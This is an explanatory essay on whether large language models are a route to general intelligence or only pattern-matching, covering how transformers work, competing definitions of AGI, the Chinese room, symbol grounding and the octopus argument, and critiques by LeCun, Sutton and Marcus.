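# Are large language models a path to general intelligence or only pattern-matching, and what does the answer mean for forecasting AI risk?

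## How language models are built, and the four questions in dispute

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system with the breadth of human intellectual ability, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has made AGI its stated mission. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs lead to AGI. Some hold that the models only recombine statistical patterns in their training text. Others think LLMs are useful but won't lead to AGI, and still others see them as a route to it or an early form of it. This disagreement affects forecasts of AI progress and judgements about which risks deserve attention first.

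Much of it turns on what people take an LLM to be, so the machinery comes first.

### One sentence through a model

Before the words "The baseball player swung the bat" reach the network, a program called a tokenizer splits them into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a vocabulary that developers fix before training. The tokenizer usually gives each common word its own token and splits rarer words into parts, though not always where a linguist would. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Tokenization causes some odd failures. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that OpenAI's GPT-3 read "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41", which explains much of why LLMs can struggle with arithmetic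 on long numbers.

Each token then becomes a word vector, or embedding, which is a list of numbers that the network learned in training. In the original transformer, the list had 512 entries. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation, and modern LLMs still use it. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, which makes arithmetic on word vectors possible. The network also adds information about each token's position, since attention alone ignores word order. At this stage the vector doesn't depend on the surrounding words, so "bat" starts with the same embedding in a sentence about baseball as in one about caves. The rest of the transformer then changes each vector based on the others, as *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (Popescu-Belis, 2026) explains.

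Attention does the mixing. From every token's vector the network computes three further vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update "bat", it multiplies the query for "bat" with the key of each token so far, which gives one score per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The network then takes the weighted sum of the values and adds it to the vector for "bat". In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues:

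Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here Q, K and V are matrices containing the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key. Dividing the scores by √dₖ keeps them from growing so large that training becomes very slow.

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose that only two entries in the vector for "bat" matter, one for sport and one for animals, and that both start at 1. Attention puts a weight of 0.7 on "baseball", 0.2 on "swung" and 0.1 on everything else. The values are (+1, −1) for "baseball", (+0.5, −0.5) for "swung" and zero for the rest. The weighted sum is then (0.8, −0.8), and adding it moves "bat" to (1.8, 0.2), leaving little of the animal sense. The example word comes from Keller and Eisenmann, and entries in real vectors rarely have such clear meanings. Word order matters because attention in the usual kind of LLM excludes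 later tokens. In "The bat struck the baseball", the vector for "bat" can't use information from "baseball", although the vectors for any words after "baseball" can use both.

Several of these attention operations, called heads, run in parallel, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. The original design used eight. A small network called a feed-forward layer then transforms each token's vector separately. The 2017 transformer stacked six such pairs of layers, and current models stack dozens. After the final pair, the network uses the last token's vector to compute a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. After "swung the bat", a full stop might get 0.3, "and" 0.2 and "zebra" almost 0. The software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative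 AI for Mathematical Research*, describes an LLM as a function from finite sequences of tokens to probability distributions over the vocabulary. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, determine which function it computes.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. In pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through the network and compare its probabilities at each position with the token that came next. The penalty is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right token, so a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3, and 0.5 gives about 0.7. An algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Developers can train on so much text because the next token serves as the label, and nobody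 has to add labels by hand. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that its model, whose weights anyone can download, has 1.6 trillion parameters, was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens and can take in a million tokens at a time.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text rather than answering questions. According to Popescu-Belis, GPT-3 had not learned from its training data that an answer should follow a question, so a rewording of the question was just as good a continuation. Around 2022, OpenAI addressed this by training on examples of instructions and good responses, then using reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Millière and Buckner describe the version that uses human feedback. People rank alternative responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings as a score, and developers adjust the language model towards responses that score highly.

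Other rewards need no human judge because a program can check the result, such as whether a mathematics answer is right or whether code passes its tests. Developers train "reasoning" models to produce a long run of intermediate tokens before the answer, and Keller and Eisenmann cite evidence that this improves performance on tasks involving logic. Developers now put much of their work into supplying problems. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a later DeepSeek model, describes a standard training procedure after pretraining and attributes essentially all the observed gains to larger, more varied and more checkable sets of tasks and practice environments.

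Training with rewards changes the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. Pretraining favours tokens that a writer would have been likely to put next, whereas rewarding correct proofs favours tokens that tend to lead to a correct proof, whether or not anybody has written such a text. Calling the model a "next-token predictor" does not settle how far reward training adds new abilities rather than drawing out ones the model already had from pretraining.

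### Models as agents

On its own, a model produces text and stops. Liu defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and repeated turns. To use a tool, the model outputs a request in a set format, such as a literature search with its search terms. The harness detects the request, runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model continues. Other tools run code, edit files or operate a browser. A harness can also store notes between sessions, condense a long history, and start more copies of the model to work on parts of a job. Many programmers use harnesses daily, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single question and answer as the limiting case of an agent, with one call to the model and no actions.

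A harness can change what a system achieves without changing its parameters. Liu reports that GPT-5.5 Pro, in its ordinary web interface, gave a wrong proof for a question about algebraic groups. GPT-5.5 found a proof in 44 minutes inside a harness called Rethlas, where one agent writes proofs and another with a fresh context referees them. That proof was correct except for one citation, which did not contain what the proof needed. Liu works with the developers of Rethlas and chose the cases, so this is evidence that a harness can matter a good deal, but it doesn't show how much harnesses usually matter.

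In the narrow sense, an LLM in 2026 still outputs one token after another, and *DeepSeek-V4* still describes a transformer. But "a next-token predictor trained on text" leaves out the images and sound that many models now take in as tokens, the training by reward, and the harness. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, accepts that engineers build and train LLMs by next-token prediction, but argues that the word "just" understates what they are, because next-token prediction alone does not clearly answer quite simple questions about their output. In an argument about "LLMs", one person may also mean the pretrained network and another an agent with a search engine and a week of saved notes, and evidence about one does not automatically hold for the other.

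### Three definitions of AGI

"General intelligence" is even more loosely defined. A 2007 survey collected about seventy definitions of intelligence, and definitions of AGI vary in both the criteria they use and the level they require.

One approach compares a system with a person across the range of intellectual tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning on the spot, memory, vision and speed. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have replaced both, so the scores show where things stood in 2025. The paper also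 warns that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is closer to what most people would notice, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that it leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. *Our principles* (2026), a newer statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeats the company's mission but does not define AGI.

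François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by skill alone. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, given its prior knowledge and the amount of practice it gets. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice on tasks neither could prepare for, the one that becomes more skilled is more intelligent. On this view, skill by itself is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce any amount of it with enough data or built-in knowledge. For example, a chess program can play well without any of the broadly useful abilities that a person needs to learn to play well. The ARC-AGI puzzles grew out of this definition.

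Suppose developers train a system on millions of examples from each occupation, and it does bookkeeping, programming, contract drafting and most other paid work better than people do, without supervision. It meets OpenAI's definition. But if it needs another few million examples to learn a new occupation that a person picks up in a fortnight, it is not very intelligent by Chollet's measure. Whether it matches a well-educated adult depends on abilities that the jobs may never have tested directly, such as retaining this month's experience next month. A harness that stores notes can hide a gap in memory, so Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and do not accept them as a substitute for the missing ability.

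The definitions also clash over real systems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It tested the claim against several families of definition, using published evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed only where performance on a chosen set of tasks was enough. It failed under the ten-abilities approach and under Chollet's, and the economic definition gave no verdict because there was too little evidence about jobs. The evidence was the same throughout, so the differences between the verdicts come from the definitions. One person did the scoring and the models have improved since, so the verdicts may have changed.

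### Four questions in one phrase

Someone who calls an LLM "only pattern-matching", or a "stochastic parrot", the linguist Emily Bender's 2021 phrase for a model that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning, could be making a claim about any of four things:

- the mechanism, meaning how the network gets from input to output;
- understanding, meaning whether the system grasps what the text is about;
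- the route, meaning whether this approach leads to AGI;
- the danger, meaning whether the system could do serious harm.

An answer to one question on this list doesn't settle the next, though it is easy to assume it does. It takes one argument to get from "the model only predicts words" to "it understands nothing," another to get from there to "it will never be generally intelligent," and a third to conclude that there is nothing to fear.

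Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for concluding that a language model does not understand merely because it computes next-token probabilities. A piano can produce harmony even though it is a set of hammers striking strings, and a brain can likewise be described as a set of firing neurons. To justify the conclusion, a critic has to show that nothing that computes next-token probabilities could do whatever understanding requires. Fluent behaviour does not prove that a model understands, either. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that stored a suitable reply to anything anyone might say to it. It would talk like an adult, but most philosophers deny that it would be intelligent. Millière and Buckner think LLMs are more than Blockheads, but they treat the Blockhead hypothesis as the one that has to be ruled out, and look for evidence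 against it in the inner workings of trained models as well as in test scores.

Two people who agreed on every measurement and knew exactly how a language model works inside might still disagree about whether it understands, because they could define understanding differently. Keller and Eisenmann describe a framework in which a machine can understand on an "ability-based" account, because it succeeds at the relevant tasks, but not on a "model-based" account, because it lacks the right internal representations.

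Whether language models understand also doesn't settle whether they are a route to AGI. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of autonomy and work, not understanding, so a system that understood nothing would qualify if it could do the work autonomously. Conversely, a six-year-old understands many sentences but falls far short of the standard of a well-educated adult. A model might likewise understand what it processes but fall short of AGI because it cannot retain what it learns.

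Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of dangerous AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One could engineer new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and another could carry out multi-stage cyberattacks on power grids or financial systems. Neither would need a sense of rhythm or the ability to recall a film's plot, though both count towards their AGI score. Danger also depends on access, since a model that can only return text to a careful reader has fewer ways to do damage than the same model in a harness that can run commands. Reaching AGI would not by itself determine whether a system is dangerous, because all three definitions describe what a system can do or learn and leave out what it aims at, who directs it and whether people could stop it.

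The four questions are related. If a model works mostly by retrieval, it should fail on problems unlike those in its training data. That would be evidence against language models as a path to AGI and against some of the dangers, but not against harms that a skilled user could cause with well-known methods.

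## The case that a system trained on text cannot understand it

Philosophers argued about whether computers could understand language long before LLMs existed. By 1980, Roger Schank's group at Yale had programs that answered questions about short stories. If a man in a story ordered a hamburger, got it burnt and stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, even though this wasn't stated in the story. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, called this view "strong AI" and argued against it with a thought experiment now known as the Chinese room.

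### The Chinese room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing other symbols back. Searle doesn't know that the batches are background information, a story and some questions about it, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. Eventually the rules become so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about stories in English equally well, but he understands only the English. In handling the Chinese, he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

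The argument does not depend on the type of program. The man could use an LLM's parameters instead of the rules and do the multiplications by hand, though it would take him an extremely long time. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Searle meant his argument to cover neural networks as well as programs with explicit rules.

According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Some defenders say that the man would then contain two subsystems, one for each language. Searle replied that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the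 Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. The only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough.

Searle has a good case that right answers don't prove understanding, and Block's stored-reply machine supports the same conclusion. The memorising step is weaker, because Searle infers that the system can't understand from the fact that it is part of a man who doesn't. A part can have properties that the whole lacks. For example, a man's heart weighs about 300 grams, but the man weighs far more. So the thought experiment leaves open whether the system understands. Searle thought that a machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's to understand, but Coelho Mollo and Millière complain that he never explains what understanding is.

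### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a machine could have meaning of their own. The words in a book get their meaning from the people who read it, and the same might be true of a computer's symbols. Harnad's example is a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Looking up one unfamiliar word leads only to more unfamiliar words. Someone who already had a language might manage by drawing on it and on their experience of the world, as people do when they decipher ancient scripts. Harnad thought that nobody could learn a first language this way, and that a purely symbolic machine faced much the same task.

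Harnad's solution, proposed in 1990, was to ground the basic symbols in perception. A system would keep copies of what its senses received, learn which features separate horses from anything it might confuse with them, and attach the name "horse" to the result. It could then define other words using the ones it had grounded. Harnad thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning those features.

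A text-only LLM is a neural network with no sensory input. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore restate Harnad's question as the "vector grounding problem". An LLM's word vectors are less arbitrary than the strings in a dictionary, because training gives words with similar uses nearby vectors. But those positions come entirely from text, and it is still unclear what would make a vector refer to horses and not just lie close to the vector for "donkey".

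### The octopus

By 2020, researchers were describing models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 as "understanding" language. The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, objected. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker is trying to convey or get done. Meaning is then a relation between the two:

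M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents. A pair (e, i) belongs to M if people can use e to evoke i, and understanding e means working out i from it. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window, though intents can also concern abstract things such as bank accounts. Bender and Koller distinguish intent from conventional meaning, the part that stays the same whenever people use an expression. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener can tell from the conventional meaning only that the phrase refers to a French emperor, and has to work out from the situation that the photographer wants a hand inside the coat.

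Their argument has three premises:

1. To understand language, a system must have learned the relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only form. By "language model" they mean any system trained only to predict strings.
3. Form alone doesn't carry enough information to learn that relation.

It follows that a language model can't learn meaning, and more text won't help.

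In the illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. O, a very intelligent octopus, taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at statistics, and it learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. O manages small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. O has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to do with similar messages. A may well accept this, but only because A assumes a person wrote it and supplies the meaning. Later, a bear chases A, who has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and O can't help. Bender and Koller also gave A's bear message to GPT-2, and one of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store.

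Two further cases do not require creative advice. In the first, a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, has to run a program. In the second, a model trained on large amounts of English text and many photographs, but never the two together, has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are unfair, but argue that the unfairness shows what is missing from the training data.

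Bender and Koller also reject the idea that children learn language just by listening. Dutch children who watched German television didn't learn German from it, and infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a live speaker but not from recordings. These findings are good reasons to think that children need interaction, but they are weaker evidence about a language model, which learns quite differently and is trained on trillions of words.

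In their 2020 paper, Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning if its data included more than form, such as photographs paired with text. They also accept that unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should return for a given input, could provide "partial grounding" to a learner equipped to interpret them. Developers now train models on images, on people's rankings of answers and on whether code passes its tests. By the paper's definition, a model with that training is no longer a pure language model. Taken literally, the paper's argument therefore applies to a network that has only been pretrained on text, not to today's ChatGPT or Claude.

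### The stochastic parrot

Bender (2026) still applies the conclusion to current chatbots, describing them in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* as more complex than the chatbots of the 1960s but still "only manipulating linguistic form". On this account, people make sense of any text by imagining a mind behind it, even when there isn't one.

The best-known version of this claim comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which describes a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning". In an October 2024 interview, published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender said that the phrase "stochastic parrots" draws on the image of the bird, but that the verb "to parrot",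 meaning to repeat without understanding, is a better source for the metaphor.

One of the interviewers objected that models produce text nobody has written before. Bender replied that the word "stochastic" in "stochastic parrot" already covers this, because the output is drawn at random from a probability distribution and doesn't have to repeat the training text word for word. Bender also said the phrase was no insult to a language model because it was "just a description". Bender didn't deny that models that handle images might contain some mapping between text and pictures, which fits the 2020 concession about photographs, but thought fluent text would lead people to overestimate that mapping. For those models, the disagreement is partly about how much of the relation between text and pictures they have learned.

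The 2021 description covers both how a model produces text and what the model lacks, and it could be wrong about either. Researchers can investigate whether "stitching together" sequences is accurate by looking inside trained models. The claim that models lack meaning is harder to test. Bender's reply allows for novel text, so producing it wouldn't count against the claim, and a test score would count only if someone had specified what a system without meaning can't do.

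### Meaning, reference and feedback

Specialists still disagree. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers who responded agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The main replies to Bender and Koller reject different parts of their argument.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept gets most of its meaning from its role among other concepts, and that meaning doesn't have to come from a link to things in the world. People understand "justice", "perpetual motion machine" and "aphid-sized accordion" even though there is no object for the words to refer to. Even "postage stamp" doesn't depend on what stamps look like. If a country issued stamps made of glass, or stamps too small to see, people would still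 recognise them as stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to letters to get the letters delivered. People's concepts shaped the text they wrote, so a model might recover some of the concepts' roles from text, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a word without a referent has no meaning. It less clearly answers Bender and Koller, whose definition allows for abstract and hypothetical worlds. They also anticipate the argument, saying that relations between words only weakly reflect meaning because they leave out what people use language to convey. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even if a word's meaning lies in the inferences people draw from it, those inferences need some contact with the world, such as someone pointing and saying "this is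 a cat". Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and think that senses would enrich a model's concepts but aren't needed to make them meaningful. They cite findings that text-only models recover much of the structure of colour space and need only a few examples to match it to real colours. If this holds widely, the octopus would have much less to learn on its first trip ashore than the story suggests.

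Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that words need a link to the world, but deny that each speaker has to make that link personally. Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, and it falsely credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano. The name refers to Peano because of its history in Luke's speech community, even though the one thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the name would refer to nobody. LLMs are trained on words with that kind of history, so the words they produce may refer too.

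The question is then whether a model is more like Luke or the ants, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen consider a similar requirement and say models should not be held to a higher standard than children, who use names successfully without being able to explain what they are doing. They also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and still seems able to talk about Peano. But Izzy is human, and readers will readily grant him intentions that they might deny to a model.

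Bender and Koller could be right about understanding even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right about reference. Mandelkern and Linzen note that they ask whether a model's words refer, whereas the octopus argument is mainly about whether a model can learn what the words refer to. O's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts even though O couldn't pick one out on a beach.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on human feedback after pretraining can give even a text-only model the causal and historical links to the world that its internal states need in order to be about anything. Suppose people mark an answer down for putting the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Their ratings depend partly on where the tower is, so its location affects the model's parameters by a route other than predicting text. The link is only as reliable as the raters, who may reward a confident mistake if they share it. Coelho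 Mollo and Millière consider images neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of grounding. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) relies less on feedback. It suggests that people's use of words to refer to things has left traces in the relations between words, which training can turn into stable numerical relations inside a model.

Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they are not claiming grounded models understand anything. So their reply, like Mandelkern and Linzen's, could succeed even if Bender and Koller are right about understanding. Piantadosi and Hill challenge Bender and Koller more directly by disputing what meaning is.

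### What the argument predicts

Even if Bender and Koller are right that a system trained only on form understands nothing, it does not follow that the system will fail at any particular task. The man in Searle's room gives perfect answers, though Searle thinks he understands no Chinese. Predicting a failure requires the further premise that some task is impossible without understanding.

Bender and Koller think that helping A with the bear "requires the ability to map accurately between words and real-world entities", and that O's use of language "will eventually diverge" from that of someone who has this ability. They argue that people keep finding new things to say about a changing world, so O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But this argument assumes that a system without understanding can only memorise. Searle's own example of a machine that understands nothing is an adding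 machine, which gives the right total even for numbers that nobody has entered before.

The tasks that they put beyond a pure language model differ a good deal in what they require:

| Task | What the system must produce | Could text supply what is needed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick out a coconut from several objects | A physical choice | Only a description to match against the objects |
| Count the jumping dogs in a photograph | A number | No, it depends on the picture |
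| Run a Java program | The program's output | Partly, through unit tests and worked examples |
| Tell A how to fight off a bear with sticks | Practical advice | Largely, through writing about bears, sticks and weapons |
| Complete "Three plus five equals" | One word | Yes |

Picking out a coconut is a fair test of whether O can connect the word to the object, but people often fail this kind of test too. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, yet they understand most of what they read about elms. The photograph question is a better test, because the imagined system has been trained on many photos of dogs and lacks only the connection between the photos and the words. Captioned images supply that connection, so the success of models trained on them wouldn't count against the 2020 argument.

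The clearest prediction concerns the sum. Four of GPT-2's five attempts at "Three plus five equals" gave a wrong number (seven, six, ten and five), and the other gave none. Bender and Koller concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". The prediction was wrong, and within two years Piantadosi and Hill could list complex quantitative reasoning among the successes of models trained to predict text. Today's systems can do research mathematics, although their additional training means they are no longer pure language models in the 2020 sense.

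Bender and Koller could respond that arithmetic never required understanding. They prepared a similar response for machine translation, because researchers had begun to build systems from separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired translations. If those systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, Bender and Koller wrote, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, and they would have to infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This response is consistent and may be true, but someone who gives it each time a model succeeds can't use the argument to predict what models will fail at next.

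Bender's 2026 article presents a more cautious version of the premise, again using translation. In "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence", the word "they" most likely means the police. If "feared" becomes "advocated", it most likely means the protestors, and a French translation may need a different pronoun. Bender accepts that a system can approximate these choices from patterns in text, but holds that getting them right in general requires understanding the text and knowing about the social world it describes. Testing this claim would require a prediction of how often, or on which sentences, a system that relies on patterns should fail when a competent human translator would not. The article doesn't predict either.

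## The case that language models are useful but a dead end

Many of the researchers who doubt that LLMs lead to AGI accept that the models are useful. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, calls them "an amazing scientific breakthrough" but estimates that skilled use of language is only a fifth or a quarter of intelligence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks LLMs do very well at coding and mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and François Chollet, whose definition of intelligence gave rise to the ARC-AGI puzzles, also think LLMs are useful but not a path to AGI. The four disagree about what is missing, but they all say what today's models should be unable to do, which makes their arguments easier to test than Searle's or Bender's.

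### Errors in long answers

An LLM picks one token and then has to continue from it. In talks in 2023, LeCun argued that this dooms long answers. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, that these errors are independent, and that the model can never get back. An answer of n tokens is then right only if every token is, which gives

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01 and n is 1,000, or about a page and a half of text, the result is about 0.00004, so the model would get roughly one answer in 23,000 right.

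The arithmetic is correct, but errors aren't independent, and they can be corrected. At an average error rate of 1%, ten answers of a thousand tokens each contain about 100 errors in total. If all 100 fall in one answer, the other nine have none. Errors also cluster within an answer, because a good model hardly ever gets the grammar or a repeated name wrong. If only 20 of the thousand tokens carry a 1% risk of error and the rest carry none, the whole answer is right about 82% of the time.

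A model can also write a wrong step, notice it and go back. Sometimes a harness arranges the checking, as Rethlas does with its referee agent. If the system catches and repairs a share r of its errors, the formula becomes (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ. With e still at 0.01, the results are:

| Share of errors repaired | Chance that 1,000 tokens are right | Chance that 10,000 tokens are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
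| None | 0.00004 | Practically 0 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Reasoning models often write tens of thousands of tokens before correctly answering a hard mathematics problem, so LeCun's assumptions can't be right for them. But part of his argument survives, as the last column shows. To stay as reliable, a model writing an answer ten times as long needs a tenfold lower rate of unrepaired errors, and repairing errors requires a way to check the work. Programs can test code and verify formal proofs, but nothing comparable exists for a marketing strategy. This weaker version of the argument implies that models will do best where answers can be checked. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) expects the same of that OpenAI model.

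### Text and the physical world

LeCun's current argument is mainly about what text leaves out. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that language had turned out to be easy for machines and the real world hard, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report of the event. He thinks LLMs suit code and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, but most information about the world is much less predictable.

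Predicting video is harder than predicting text, partly for mathematical reasons. A language model's vocabulary is small enough for the network to give every possible next token a probability. A network can't do that for the next frame of a video, because even an image of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Developers could instead train the network to output a single best guess at the pixels, but if a ball might bounce left or right, the guess with the smallest average error is a picture with two faint balls. Much of the detail in a video, such as the exact movement of leaves, is also unpredictable and irrelevant.

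LeCun therefore wants networks to predict an abstract summary of what happens next, leaving out details that are unpredictable or unnecessary. A system could use such a world model to plan by predicting the result of each of several actions and picking the one that brings it closest to its goal. LeCun left Meta to build world models at his company AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers LLMs a dead end.

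Video generators show that networks can handle high-dimensional, continuous data. They generate one plausible video at a time, so they don't need to assign a probability to every possible video. But a plausible video of someone stacking plates doesn't show how hard a robot should grip them. LeCun's case is therefore stronger as an argument about planning than about the kind of data.

Sutton also wants world models, but of a different kind. In a July 2026 speech reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026), he called it extremely narrow to think of a world model as a low-level physics simulator, and said a proper one should answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" LeCun's abstract summaries could meet some of this objection, although a model seems unlikely to learn much about job satisfaction from video.

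### Driverless cars and household robots

In Seoul, LeCun offered two pieces of evidence. Nobody has built a robot that can do a job without training for it, and nobody has built a Level 5 car, meaning one that can drive anywhere a person could. But a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice.

Waymo's driverless cars nevertheless now carry passengers, though only in areas and conditions the company has approved. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the service was providing more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. Waymo analysed over 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. The company was assessing its own cars, but luck can't plausibly explain so large a gap over that distance.

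On 11 November, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, but it then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

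A machine can evidently drive more safely than people on most of the roads it uses and still misread a scene that a learner driver would understand. LeCun is right that there is no Level 5 car, but that is weak evidence about LLMs in particular. Waymo's cars run a dedicated driving system with cameras, radar and laser sensors, so their record is evidence about AI in general. For the same reason, Waymo's safety record does little to support the view that LLMs are the route to AGI.

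The comparison with a teenager also leaves out the roughly sixteen years of seeing and moving that come before the first driving lesson. In talks in 2024, LeCun himself estimated that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as an LLM of the time had from text. This is a good reason to doubt that text is enough, but it also means that a human driver has learned from far more data than a few hours of practice provide.

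Robots are a closer test of LLMs, because some developers now start with a network pretrained on text and images and then train it to output movements. Physical Intelligence did this with *π0.5* (2025), and its robots tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in the training data. The robots had still trained on many demonstrations of similar chores, so the result doesn't contradict LeCun's claim about robots without training. Hardware causes some of the delay. In an interview, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), Sutton says that ordinary robots break too easily to learn by trial and error. He is involved in a Beijing project to build robots that can withstand months of such learning.

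### Distribution shift and symbols

The construction closure is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it later meets. Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks handle such differences badly. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he describes a small network that learned to copy binary numbers. He trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0. Given an odd number, it got the last digit wrong, because training had only pushed that output towards 0. A person who sees that 1010 gives 1010 and 1100 gives 1100 will guess that 1011 gives 1011.

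Marcus proposes combining neural networks with symbols, meaning explicit variables and rules that apply to any value. A one-line program that returns its input copies odd numbers as easily as even ones. Modern LLMs can also copy unfamiliar strings, so the original failure no longer applies to them. Their training data are so broad that it is now harder to find cases that really are unfamiliar.

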